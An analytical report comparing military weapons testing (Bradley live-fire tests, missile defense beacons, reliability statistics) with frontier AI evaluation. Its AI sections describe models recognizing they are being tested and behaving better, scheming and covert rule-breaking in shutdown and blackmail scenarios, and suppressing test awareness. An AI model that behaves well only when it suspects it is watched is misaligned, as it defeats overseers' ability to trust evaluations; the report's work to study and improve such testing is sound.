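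The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 on March 12, 2024 (U.S. Department of Defense, *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production*, 2024). In 2013, it had expected to do so in 2019. The test office delivered its report before the decision, as the law required, but by then very little was left to decide. Customers had already received more than 990 aircraft, and Lockheed was building 156 a year, the most it could manage. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) called the decision "more of a technicality".

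The report also mainly assessed an older version of the aircraft, Block 3F, and covered tests of later upgrades in an annex, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. By then Lockheed was building aircraft for a new set of computers, whose software was so unstable that some test pilots had to restart the radar in mid-flight. The military refused to accept these aircraft for nearly a year, and Lockheed parked them at its factories. So the Pentagon could still reject aircraft that did not work, even though it had lost most of its choice about how many to build.

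### A rocket launcher that arrived on time

The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a strategy much like the Sergeant York's. Companies competed for 32 months, the Army ran one combined developmental and operational test, and the winner started low-rate production while it finished the design. The launcher was ready for its first unit in March 1983, just over six years after the program began and only four months late, so concurrency does not always lead to trouble.

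GAO put most weight on the launcher's simplicity. It worked like artillery, so it did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones. It also needed no radar and did not have to keep up with tanks at the front. The Sergeant York had all of these requirements. Both programs used existing technology, but the launcher's parts were much easier to combine.

The Army had also set aside time to test production launchers before it committed to full-scale production, whereas its original plan for the Sergeant York had no such test until afterwards. The launcher still had reliability and accuracy problems when full-scale production began, but its reliability was only 1 percent below the minimum. GAO did not establish why the Army went ahead, but suggested that the small shortfall and a second operational test had given officials confidence.

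Two programs are too few to show whether the launcher succeeded because it was simple or because the Army tested it in time. Either explanation supports testing a finished frontier model before committing to it. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, so they have more reason to test than the launcher's managers had.

### The middle tier

A program can also take a route that does not require the test. The middle tier of acquisition falls outside the test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times (2026). The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but in February 2026 it was still following only 15 of roughly 110. The Army bought its IVAS headset through the middle tier.

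The count of 110 includes small projects, and a service can still test a weapon that the office does not follow. But the middle-tier route is no longer minor. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is investing more than $49 billion in 23 of the most expensive middle-tier projects. In June 2026 GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier projects. That seems sensible, at least for the expensive ones, because the office's own staff worry that the services will use this route to avoid tests.

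Program managers also have a legitimate reason to look for a faster route, because a single large test near the end of development finds faults when they are slow and expensive to fix. In December 2025, GAO recommended lighter, repeated testing. Testers would help plan the program from the start, try out successive versions, and get regular comments from users. They would also use digital twins, virtual copies of the weapon that allow far more trials than a real range. With the field radio, a squad might try a rough prototype every two months. If soldiers couldn't work the menu in wet gloves, they would find out while the problem could still be fixed by editing software.

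GAO based this advice on how leading companies develop products. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases already include some of it, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier mostly do not. GAO found no sign of these practices in the plans of the weapons programs it examined, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work for a tank or a missile. Testers who have spent years improving a weapon may also find it hard to judge it impartially. Repeated trials are a good way to find faults early, but somebody who did not help with the design should still run the last one, on the version that troops will get.

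### Tested and released models

Early checkpoints, such as those of GPT-5 that OpenAI gave to outside testers, are the AI counterpart of prototypes. They let testers start sooner, but the developer can keep training the model after testing begins, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it has changed. Tests of the final version, such as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, are better evidence about the released model.

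A released model can perform very differently from the version that was tested. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its second-place score on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the downloadable one. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

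Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the swap was still misleading because most people look at a leaderboard to decide which model to use. A safety test could unintentionally mislead people in the same way if the developer retrained the model after the test to make it more helpful and it also became more willing to help with an attack.

Testers have also complained about having too little time. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for only about three weeks, and only with simple software for running the model as an agent. It expected more work to bring out more ability. Some outside testing since then has not been tied to release dates, which is an improvement. Examples include METR's study of four companies' internal models and the work of the embedded assessors.

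Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the model they test may be less like the final one. It is probably best to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and then repeat a few of the most informative tests on the final version. Even a few days of retesting would be enough to notice a large change.

For some risks, testing at release is too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before then to write code and run experiments, and a model with bad intentions could do harm during that time. OpenAI's alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra came at the right time, before internal use, but the company ran it itself. If outside evaluators start only once staff rely on a model, the developer has to slow down its own research to act on a bad result, much as a defense program has to disrupt production when tests find a flaw in aircraft already being built.

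AI models also differ from weapons in their sunk costs and in how easily they can be fixed after release. A developer has paid for the training run before anyone can test the finished model, and releasing it costs comparatively little, so there is a strong reason to go ahead even if the model is disappointing. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace it for every user within days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, whereas the Pentagon has to fix aircraft one by one. Testing before release matters more for a model like Llama 4, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

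Easy updates also create a problem, because each one produces a version that the original tests did not cover. OpenAI did test the GPT-4o update, but it expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. An update can also change a system's behavior without changing the model. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code that passes instructions to the model, not the model itself. Whatever testing the company did on that change did not catch the problem.

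### When to test again

Developers cannot repeat every test after every change. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, longer than the interval between some updates. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy dealt with this by calling for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training. This is a reasonable way to catch large gains in ability, but it would have missed the GPT-4o update, which changed how the model responded to users and needed far less computing power.

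A better rule would start from the evidence for the release. For each result that it relies on, the developer would write down what the result depends on, including the version of the model, its instructions, its safeguards, its tools and its users. If any of these changes, the developer repeats the tests that depend on it before the change goes live:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Any further training | Automated tests of ability and behavior on the exact version for release |
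| New instructions or safeguards | Tests of behavior, and attempts to get around the safeguards |
| New tools, or longer work without supervision | Tests of what the model can do and chooses to do under those conditions |
| Access for new groups of users | Tests of the safeguards against the most dangerous people likely to be among them |

Developers should run the automated tests even after changes that look trivial, since OpenAI and xAI both failed to foresee the effects of theirs. If a result changes by more than it normally varies from run to run, the developer should hold the update and run the slower tests relevant to that result.

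Some retests should also happen on a fixed schedule, even if the model has not changed. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) points out that attackers invent new methods after release and that some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months of use. It concludes that testing has to continue for as long as people use a system. Trying again to break the safeguards every six months would deal with new attack methods. Slow-building harms call for studying actual users, because no test before release lasts long enough to reveal them.

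When it is unclear whether an update needs new testing, someone outside the team that wants to ship it should decide, as the Pentagon's test office did when it insisted on a new operational test of the redesigned Javelin missile.

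## Staged and realistic trials

Even if the Army tests the final version of its field radio before placing any large order, it could still make the test too easy. It could pick flat ground, tell the crews when the jamming will start, and let the company's engineers work the menus. The radio would pass, but the Army would learn little about how it performs in a war.

### How a trial becomes too easy

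The usual ways of making a trial easier all have legitimate uses. They also leave signs that an outsider can look for:

| Simplification | Legitimate reason | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative target | Engineers can check a sensor before making its job harder | The target flies straight, or carries equipment that no enemy would fit, such as the reflectors on the Sergeant York's target drones |
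| Known timetable | The range has to clear ships and aircraft from the area | The crew knew when the attack would come and from where |
| Expert operators | Testers can separate faults in the machine from mistakes by the crew | The crew includes company staff, or had more training than ordinary units get |
| Missing countermeasures | Jammers and decoys may be scarce or secret | The test plan has no jamming, decoys or return fire, although the enemy is known to use them |
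| Removed hazards | Testers stay safe, and the target survives for another shot | The vehicle carries water or dummy ammunition, or every shot avoids the fuel |

Testing a weapon without all of its equipment does not always make it look better than it is. GAO found that the F/A-18's radar warning receivers and defensive equipment were unavailable for testing, so nobody could measure how much they would help the aircraft survive.

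The same simplification can be honest or deceptive, depending on what people are told about it. Suppose testers fill a tank's fuel cells with water so that they can trace each metal fragment through the hull without a fire destroying the evidence. This is a sensible way to study fragments, but it becomes deceptive if they report that the tank survived the hit and let readers assume it was carrying fuel. Readers can reject the conclusion that a fueled tank would have survived without proving bad intent, because a test without fuel cannot show whether the fuel would have burned.

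### Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries infantry into battle alongside tanks and is armed with a 25-millimeter gun and antitank missiles. In the 1980s, its aluminum armor could not stop the more powerful Soviet antitank weapons. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who supervised weapons tests for the Pentagon, wanted to know what would happen to the crew when such a weapon hit a Bradley full of fuel and ammunition.

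The military had almost stopped doing tests of this kind. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), the last comprehensive series against armored vehicles had taken place in 1959, and the Army's computer models still relied on data from those tests. In 1984 the Pentagon started a program to fire Soviet munitions at American weapons loaded for combat. When the Pentagon had first proposed the idea, the Air Force supported it, the Marine Corps opposed it, and the Army and Navy wanted more study.

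Burton and the Army disagreed about what the tests were for. Burton wanted to find out what injured crews so that engineers could fix it. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory wanted data for its models, which estimate the damage from weapons and angles that are too expensive to test. If a shot blew up the vehicle, Burton would learn something important about the crew's chances of survival, but the modelers would lose an expensive target and most of the evidence of how the damage spread.

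The Army ran the first phase of Bradley tests in 1985, using the cavalry version, which carries five people, instead of the infantry version, which carries nine. Testers fired 68 shots at vehicles and components, but only ten at a fully loaded vehicle, and they aimed all ten to miss the stored ammunition.

General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, defended the test plan before a House subcommittee in January 1986. His testimony appears in *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023), a blog's copy of the hearing record. He said the Army already knew that some shots would cause catastrophic damage, and "There is no need to test for that." He argued that random shots would not produce usable data, and pointed out that officials in the Secretary of Defense's office had approved the plan.

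GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) mostly supported Burton. It found that the test conditions had made the vehicle look less vulnerable, and that the Army's results included no information on expected casualties or on hits that would destroy the vehicle. Thurman's argument explains the aim points but not this omission. If the Army already knew what a hit on the ammunition would do, it could have added those hits to its estimate. Suppose one hit in ten reaches the ammunition and kills all five people aboard, while the others cause one casualty each. The true average is 1.4 casualties per hit, but an estimate that leaves out the ammunition hits would be 1.

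The Army also knew less than Thurman suggested. The first phase confirmed that direct hits on ammunition were the greatest danger, but GAO reports that some of these hits appeared survivable, which only live firing had revealed. The automatic fire extinguishers unexpectedly went off in 45 percent of shots into the space they protected, even though there was no fire.

Burton and the Army counted casualties differently. Thurman said that after shot 38 the Pentagon's analyst counted five casualties and the Army three, and that they disagreed about whether to count a burst eardrum. He mentioned a general who had burst an eardrum in Vietnam and won the Distinguished Service Cross in the same action, but one general's experience is poor evidence of how most soldiers would cope. A paper from the Army's own laboratory argued that the pain and hearing loss could prevent a soldier from doing some tasks,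 though GAO found little research to settle the question.

The Army handled a set of comparison shots worse. It fired ten rounds at an enemy infantry vehicle to show that the Bradley was not unusually vulnerable. It could not get the right ammunition to store inside that vehicle, so it used American ammunition, which generally contained more explosive and could react more violently. The Army disclosed this in its draft report but left it out when it reported to Congress that the Bradley was the less vulnerable of the two. Test officials thought the substitution could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots. They may have been right, but Congress was not given the information it needed to judge.

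The best-known accusation is harder to confirm. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* says that soldiers replaced a Bradley's ammunition with cans of water the night before a test. Its source is a newspaper article about Burton's 1993 book. GAO's 1987 report describes a vehicle with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition, but that was an old M-48 tank in a different test, and the testers recorded the substitutions. The story about the Bradley may still be true, but the case against the first phase does not depend on it, because both sides agreed that the Army had aimed away from the ammunition. GAO also notes that earlier investigators did not conclude that the Army had chosen its shots to make the vehicle look better.

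### Where to aim

The second phase began in March 1986 and stopped the next month because the Army and the Pentagon could not agree on how to choose the shots. The Pentagon wanted them to follow the pattern of hits in past wars. The Army proposed to draw an ellipse around the middle of the vehicle and let the test director pick points inside it. Gunners aim for the middle, and the Army said 68 percent of shots would land in the ellipse.

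This was a statistical mistake. About 68 percent of shots fall within one standard deviation of the aim point when measured only horizontally or only vertically. For both directions together, the share inside the ellipse is 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39 percent. Shots scatter even more in real battles, because targets move and hide behind hills. Of the recorded combat hits from one common rocket-propelled grenade, only 29 percent fell inside the ellipse. The error mattered because the Army's method would have concentrated shots near the middle of the Bradley, and moving less vulnerable parts there was already controversial.

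A board of the National Academies worked out a compromise. It chose each shot's direction of attack and distance from the aim point at random, dropped near-duplicates, and counted some shots that would plainly be catastrophic without firing them. It also required every shot to pass through the crew compartment. The compromise removed the test director's discretion and saved some vehicles, but it could miss dangers that started elsewhere in the vehicle.

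Burton insisted on firing missiles from a distance, as in combat, but the Army preferred to detonate a warhead fixed to the armor, which is cheaper and more precise. GAO had recommended this kind of experiment, and when the Army compared the two methods, it found no consistent difference, although some comparisons had only three shots. If a simplification doesn't change the result, testers can use it and spend the savings on more trials.

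### Components or whole vehicles

The Army had a good case for testing components first. Engineers can fire at a fuel tank or a sheet of armor many times for the price of one vehicle, and while the design is still easy to change. In 1989 the National Academies' *Board on Army Science and Technology Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology* concluded that more careful engineering tests could have revealed, earlier and for much less money, many of the problems found by firing at loaded vehicles. It also concluded that these firings produced too little data to check the Army's models.

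Component tests can miss what happens when parts interact. GAO gives the example of an aircraft whose fuel tank leaks after a hit. Tested separately, the tank might pass, and so might an engine that takes in some fuel and recovers. In the complete aircraft, the leaking fuel can enter the engine, explode, and send flames back to the tank. Laboratory tests can mislead in a similar way. They showed that a new hydraulic fluid was less flammable than the old one, but live-fire tests with airflow suggested the opposite.

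The National Academies' board saw the test of a loaded vehicle as an independent check on the whole design process. That seems the right way to combine component and full-vehicle tests. Component tests can guide the engineers, and a few shots at the complete vehicle can show whether they missed anything. Full-vehicle testing is also fairly cheap. By December 1986, GAO put the cost of the Bradley's live-fire testing at $30 million to $35 million, in a program worth more than $10 billion.

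### The redesign and the law

The tests did improve the Bradley. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* reports that the results led the Army to change how it stowed ammunition inside the vehicle. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists more armor, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and changes to the fuel storage and fire extinguishers among the Army's improvements. But these changes came late, because the Army would already have bought more than 5,000 of its 6,882 Bradleys by the time live-fire testing ended in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

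Thurman had also argued that a Bradley's survival depended on speed, firepower and tactics as well as armor. This was reasonable, but checking it required a field test against the enemies those tactics were supposed to defeat. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the planned field tests included neither tank-heavy forces nor helicopters.

Congress required live-fire tests of new weapons in the defense act for fiscal 1987. A vehicle or aircraft covered by the law cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired realistic munitions at it while it carries "all dangerous materials" normally on board in combat. The tests focus mainly on casualties and must come early enough for engineers to correct the design.

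Under the law as the National Academies reproduce it, the Secretary of Defense could waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The Secretary had to do this before full-scale engineering development began, so a program could not wait for bad early results and then ask for a waiver.

### Missile defense

Missile defense provides a clearer example of planned deception. In June 1984, an Army interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead high above the Pacific, after three earlier attempts had missed. Nine years later, newspapers reported claims that the Army had rigged the test. GAO investigated, and its 1994 report, *Ballistic Missile Defense*, found that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union. Under the plan, if an interceptor narrowly missed the target, an explosive charge would destroy the target to make the miss look like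 a hit.

GAO found no evidence that this plan affected the successful test. In the earlier flights where the plan was in place, the interceptor had missed by too much for an explosion to look convincing. But the Army had made the target easier to find in the successful test by heating it before launch and turning it side-on to the interceptor. The hit was therefore good evidence that one object could strike another in space, but much weaker evidence that the system could find a cold warhead that wasn't side-on.

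Beacons became the main controversy when the Pentagon began intercept tests of a national missile defense in 1999. The targets flew from California toward the Marshall Islands, where the interceptors were based. No radar of the planned system was well placed to track the target through the middle of its flight, so the target carried a beacon that reported its position. The testers used those reports to send the interceptor to roughly the right part of the sky, and the interceptor then used its own sensors for the last stage.

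Philip Coyle, who directed the Pentagon's test office, objected in an August 2000 report that the tests were too limited to show how the system would perform in an attack. The tests repeated similar flight paths and used simple decoys, and the defenders knew a lot in advance about what the target and decoys would look like. The program's managers replied that the beacon did not guide the final approach and stood in for a radar that did not exist yet. They also said that they wanted to get the basic interception working before making it harder, and that safety rules limited where missiles could fly.

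Their reply is convincing for an early engineering test. If the interceptor misses because its sensor failed, engineers learn more when they know that it started in the right place. But Coyle was right that such a test cannot support a decision to rely on the system, because a real attacker will not announce the warhead's position. The program later relied less on this arrangement, and in a September 2006 test an early-warning radar in California supplied the tracking data.

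### Artificial tests of AI

AI evaluators simplify their tests for the same reasons of safety, cost and ease of scoring. A test of hacking ability usually runs on an isolated network so that the model can't harm real systems, such as a hospital's. The practice network may have no security staff watching for intruders, which makes the test too easy, but it may also lack the forgotten accounts and outdated software that make a real company easier to break into. Evaluators therefore have difficulty knowing whether the result overstates or understates the model's ability.

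Tests are also usually shorter than the work people give to AI agents. A one-hour task cannot show whether an agent will still follow its instructions after three days, when it has read thousands of files and met several unexpected obstacles.

Testers probably underestimate a model's dangerous abilities more often than they overestimate them. They may leave out a tool, such as a web browser, or give up after a few attempts, while a criminal can spend months finding better instructions. Anthropic, for example, discovered that it had left basic techniques out of some of its tests. An outsider can look for the number of attempts, the spending limit, the tools, and whether the version tested still refused requests. If doubling the spending still raises the score a lot, the testers have not found the limit of the model's ability.

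Tests of a model's intentions can be even more artificial. Evaluators may tell a model to pursue some goal at all costs, then leave it an email revealing that its developers plan to shut it down. They watch for scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while hiding those goals or its abilities. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, note that many demonstrations of scheming gave the model its conflicting goal, although there is preliminary evidence of scheming when no such goal was given. A test that supplies the goal resembles firing at a single component, because it shows how the model behaves once it has a bad goal but not how likely it is to develop one.

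### When the model recognizes the test

A gun cannot recognize that it is being tested, so one that hits a drone on a range will hit the same kind of target in a war under the same conditions. Testers can therefore improve their evidence by making the range conditions more realistic. An AI model, however, may infer from oddly convenient company emails that it is in a test, and behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. It can happen even when nobody has arranged an easy test, so checking the test plan for signs of staging will not reveal it. Repeating the test will not reveal it either if the model recognizes the test every time.

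People can program ordinary machines to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they ended. Engineers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on real roads. A language model needs no such programming, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing and it can infer that a strange situation is probably a test.

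Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The human baseline was 0.92. The experiment shows that models can recognize many tests when asked, but it didn't measure how often they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

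Evaluators get some idea of whether a model suspects a test by reading what it writes as it works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. Early in 2026, Apollo Research tried to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It saw no egregious misbehavior, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic included this in the system card. Apollo was right not to present this as a clean result, which would have reassured people more than it should have.

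Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and that change is harder to measure than the recognition. Suppose a model writes that it suspects a test in 400 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 4 of them, or 1 percent. In the other 600 runs it misbehaves 30 times, or 5 percent. The overall rate of 3.4 percent looks too low as a forecast for real use, and 5 percent seems better. But the two groups may differ in other ways, for example if the least believable scenarios also offered the least temptation to misbehave. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 600 runs without writing it down, in which case even 5 percent is too low.

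A better method is to change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, did this with OpenAI's o3. Training the model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced their rate from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from its written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognizing the tests, though the experiment does not show that all of it did.

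Researchers can also suppress patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with recognizing tests. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests, but Anthropic judged that it would still be at least as well behaved as similar recent models. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) checked this kind of method on a model whose behavior was known in advance, because the researchers had trained it to write computer code in a different style during evaluations. Suppressing its awareness of being tested made it write as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

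This is encouraging, but coding style is much simpler than a hidden goal. Suppressing the internal pattern might also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, such as its caution. If the model then misbehaves, evaluators cannot be sure it would do so in real use.

Recognizing a test may even make a model look worse than it is. A model that recognizes a blackmail scenario as implausible might play the villain because it infers that the evaluator wants a story. Bad results therefore need checking too, but good results are more worrying for a release decision because they can lead a developer to trust a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being watched.

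### Making tests more like use

One remedy is to build tests from real usage. A developer can remove personal details from past conversations and have the new model write the next reply, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Because the requests come from ordinary users, the model has few clues that it is being tested. The method also catches strange faults that no evaluator would think to look for.

The main weakness of replaying past conversations is that they show only what people asked of earlier models. They contain few opportunities for serious sabotage, because earlier models had less access and less ability. Long jobs are also difficult to replay. If an agent asks for a file that the original agent never opened, the evaluator has to restore it or make one up, and an invented file may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

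A limited release avoids this problem because the work is real. Pistillo and Stix recommend a version of it for defense agencies. Evaluators would start with controlled tests, then repeat them in realistic settings where the model has few permissions and handles only unclassified information. They would raise the stakes gradually and return to the controlled setting to study any worrying behavior more closely.

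This is a sensible plan for finding common faults, and the limits on permissions reduce the harm when something goes wrong. It works less well against a model that is deliberately hiding its goals, which could behave well until it has enough access to benefit from misbehaving. Real users also bear some of the risk, so the developer has to watch the model closely and be able to withdraw it quickly. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, so a staged release isn't an option for such a model.

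Artificial tests will still be necessary for the most dangerous behavior, because nobody should give a model a real chance to release a virus or disable a power station to see what it does. Evaluators can make these tests more believable by copying the clutter of a real workplace, and can measure how often the model still recognizes them as tests. They should publish that figure beside the result, along with what happened when they tried to suppress that recognition. After the Bradley's comparison shots, GAO similarly recommended that live-fire reports disclose each departure from combat conditions and its likely effect.

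## How many trials are enough, and which ones count

Realistic trials are expensive, so testers run few of them, and a few good results can be luck. A radio that fails on one day in five will still work throughout a three-day exercise about half the time. Testers have to work out how many trials would make a lucky pass unlikely. They also have to decide which trials to count, which can change the result as much as a fault in the weapon can.

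### Trials without a failure

The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and pass the radio only if it never fails. Its reliability, R, is the chance that it gets through one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through all n is R to the power n. A radio with 90 percent reliability has an 81 percent chance of getting through two trials and about an 18.5 percent chance of getting through 16.

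So if a radio gets through 16 trials, either its reliability is above 90 percent or it had luck that a 90 percent radio would have less than one time in five. Statisticians say that such a test shows 90 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. For a reliability R and a confidence C, the number of trials needed, rounded up, is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number grows quickly as the requirement gets stricter:

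| Reliability to be shown | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 16 |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 99.99 percent (less than 1 failure in 10,000) | 95 percent | About 30,000 |

At 95 percent confidence, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer.

A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good radios. One with a true reliability of 95 percent, above the requirement, would pass the 16-trial test only 44 percent of the time. The Army could instead run 29 trials and allow one failure. Passing would still show 90 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, and the good radio's chance of passing would rise to 57 percent. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives an example with only eight trials. Eight successes show a reliability of at least 81 percent with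 80 percent confidence, but a system needs a true reliability of about 97 percent to have a 79 percent chance of succeeding in all eight.

Only more trials can reduce both the risk of buying a bad weapon and the risk of rejecting a good one. The National Research Council found that testers often accepted a 20 percent chance of each error because they could not afford more trials. If the program manager's budget was too small for the calculated number of trials, the manager negotiated with the testers, and the test usually ended up smaller.

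The council recommended weighing the cost of extra trials against the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose the Army thinks there is an even chance that the radio is bad, and buying a bad one would waste $40 million. Extra trials that cut a bad radio's chance of passing from 20 to 10 percent would be worth $2 million. These inputs are partly guesses, but a budget set without them also depends on a guess about what mistakes cost, and nobody can examine that guess.

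A developer can send a chatbot 30,000 short requests overnight, far more trials than a missile program would run to test a fuze. The developer may need that many, because a chatbot that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests will fail a thousand times a day if it answers ten million. Developers lose this advantage when an agent works for three days on each task, or when experts have to read every answer.

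### Hours of testing

For equipment that runs continuously, testers usually count hours between failures, and the number of hours they need depends on how the equipment ages. Military testers have often assumed that a part's chance of failing in the next hour stays the same however long it has been running. This is reasonable for some electronics, but many mechanical parts become more likely to fail as they wear.

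The National Research Council worked through an example of a test to determine whether a part lasts 1,000 hours on average or only 500, with a 10 percent chance of error either way. Under the usual assumption, testers need to see 15 failures and may need up to 10,305 hours of total running time across all the parts. If they know in advance that the part wears out in a particular way, four failures and 2,980 hours are enough. Early failures are rarer in a part that wears out, so each one is stronger evidence that the part is bad. But this saving depends on knowing how the part ages. By the same kind of analysis, testers need a longer test for parts that become less likely to fail with age.

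### Twelve hundred shots in a few battles

Before the operational test of the Longbow Apache helicopter, the Army calculated that it needed about 325 chances to fire at an enemy with the new helicopter and about as many with the old one. That many would let it detect a rise in the hit rate from 50 to 60 percent, with a 10 percent chance of error in each direction. The calculation treated every chance to fire as an independent trial. But shots in the same mock battle share a crew, a hillside and the weather, so fog that hides one target probably hides the next one too.

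The same problem caused the Army's dispute over the Sergeant York. The experimentation center preferred to count the gun's 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft rather than the 51 trials. GAO does not report how many of the 51 trials used the Sergeant York and how many used the Vulcan, or how similar the results were within a trial, so readers cannot tell from its report how much evidence the 1,200 chances provided.

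An illustration with made-up numbers gives some idea. Imagine 30 trials with 40 engagements each, 1,200 in all. The correlation within a trial, ρ, is 0 if engagements in the same trial are no more alike than engagements in different trials, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. With m engagements in each trial, N engagements carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

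The 1,200 engagements are worth about 245 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 59 if it is 0.5. Adding more engagements to the same trials hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the engagements in each trial raises the equivalent number of independent engagements from 245 to only about 270, whereas doubling the number of trials raises it to 490.

The center was therefore right that 51 trials contained more information than 51 yes-or-no results, but it would have been wrong to treat the 1,200 engagements as independent tests. Analysts can use the trials and engagements together, without assuming the engagements are unrelated, by fitting a mixed-effects model. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how these models estimate both overall performance and how much results vary from one day or group to another.

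AI evaluators run into this problem whenever they repeat a small set of tasks. Running 20 tasks 50 times each produces 1,000 results, but if the correlation between results within a task is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 39 independent results. The repetitions are good evidence of how consistently the model performs on those 20 tasks, but weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

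### What counts as a failure

A weapon's measured availability, the share of time it is ready for use, depends heavily on the definition. A simple formula divides the average time between failures by the sum of that time and the average repair time. The Sergeant York averaged 21 hours between failures and 2.01 hours per repair, so the formula gives 21 / 23.01, or 91 percent. That would have met the 90 percent requirement, but the Army's figures were 64 percent at best, and 33 percent when delays for parts and paperwork were included.

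The 91 percent combines 21 hours from the developmental test with 2.01 hours from the operational test, so it is not a real measurement. The gun may have broken down more often in mock battles. The 21-hour figure also counted only failures that affected the gun's mission, so other faults and routine maintenance may have added downtime. With 21 hours between failures, each failure would have to put the gun out of action for about 12 hours to lower availability to 64 percent, and for about 43 hours to lower it to 33 percent.

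The figure that includes waiting is the most useful to a commander, because a gun that needs a part from another continent cannot fire until the part arrives. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), written for the Navy's operational testers, treats supply and support as part of availability, along with reliability and ease of repair. The 33 percent figure may still have been too pessimistic, because a new weapon's supply chain usually improves as more units receive it.

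Testers also have to decide how serious a fault must be to count. Under the Army's rules for the Longbow Apache, a malfunction that the crew found before takeoff and fixed within 15 minutes did not count as a mission failure. This is sensible, because a short delay rarely ruins a mission, but a two-hour limit would have made the same helicopter look more reliable. Software leaves even more room for argument. The Navy's test plan for one shipboard command system, for example, counted faults that cost the system "some significant mission capability".

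The Army wrote definitions like these before the test, and a scoring team applied them to each incident. The Air Force gave the job to a board with members from the test agency, the program office and the commands that would use and support the weapon. The board excluded the contractor, but the program office also wanted good results. Testers could reduce the influence of that interest by describing each incident to the board without saying how close the weapon was to passing.

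### Throwing out a trial

Testers have to exclude some trials. If the range's computers crash halfway through a mock battle, the result may not reflect how well the weapon works. But exclusions can also make a bad weapon look better than it is. A radio that works in 14 of 20 trials has a success rate of 70 percent. If the program office persuades the testers that weather caused four of the six failures, and they exclude those trials, the rate rises to 14 out of 16, or 88 percent.

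The National Research Council therefore recommended defining a valid trial, a "no-test" and an engagement opportunity in advance, in consultation with the Pentagon's test office. The rules should also cover what happens to data from a trial that stops early because of an accident or broken instruments. Someone with no stake in the result should decide any cases the rules don't cover, preferably before learning the trial's outcome.

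A battle without a threat cannot show whether a gun protects anyone, so the Army's test agency could reasonably drop such trials of the Sergeant York, depending on why there was no threat. Dropping a trial would do little harm if the pilots had flown to the wrong valley, but it would remove one of the gun's successes if they had stayed away because they feared the gun. A fair rule for dropping trials should therefore depend only on things the weapon could not have affected.

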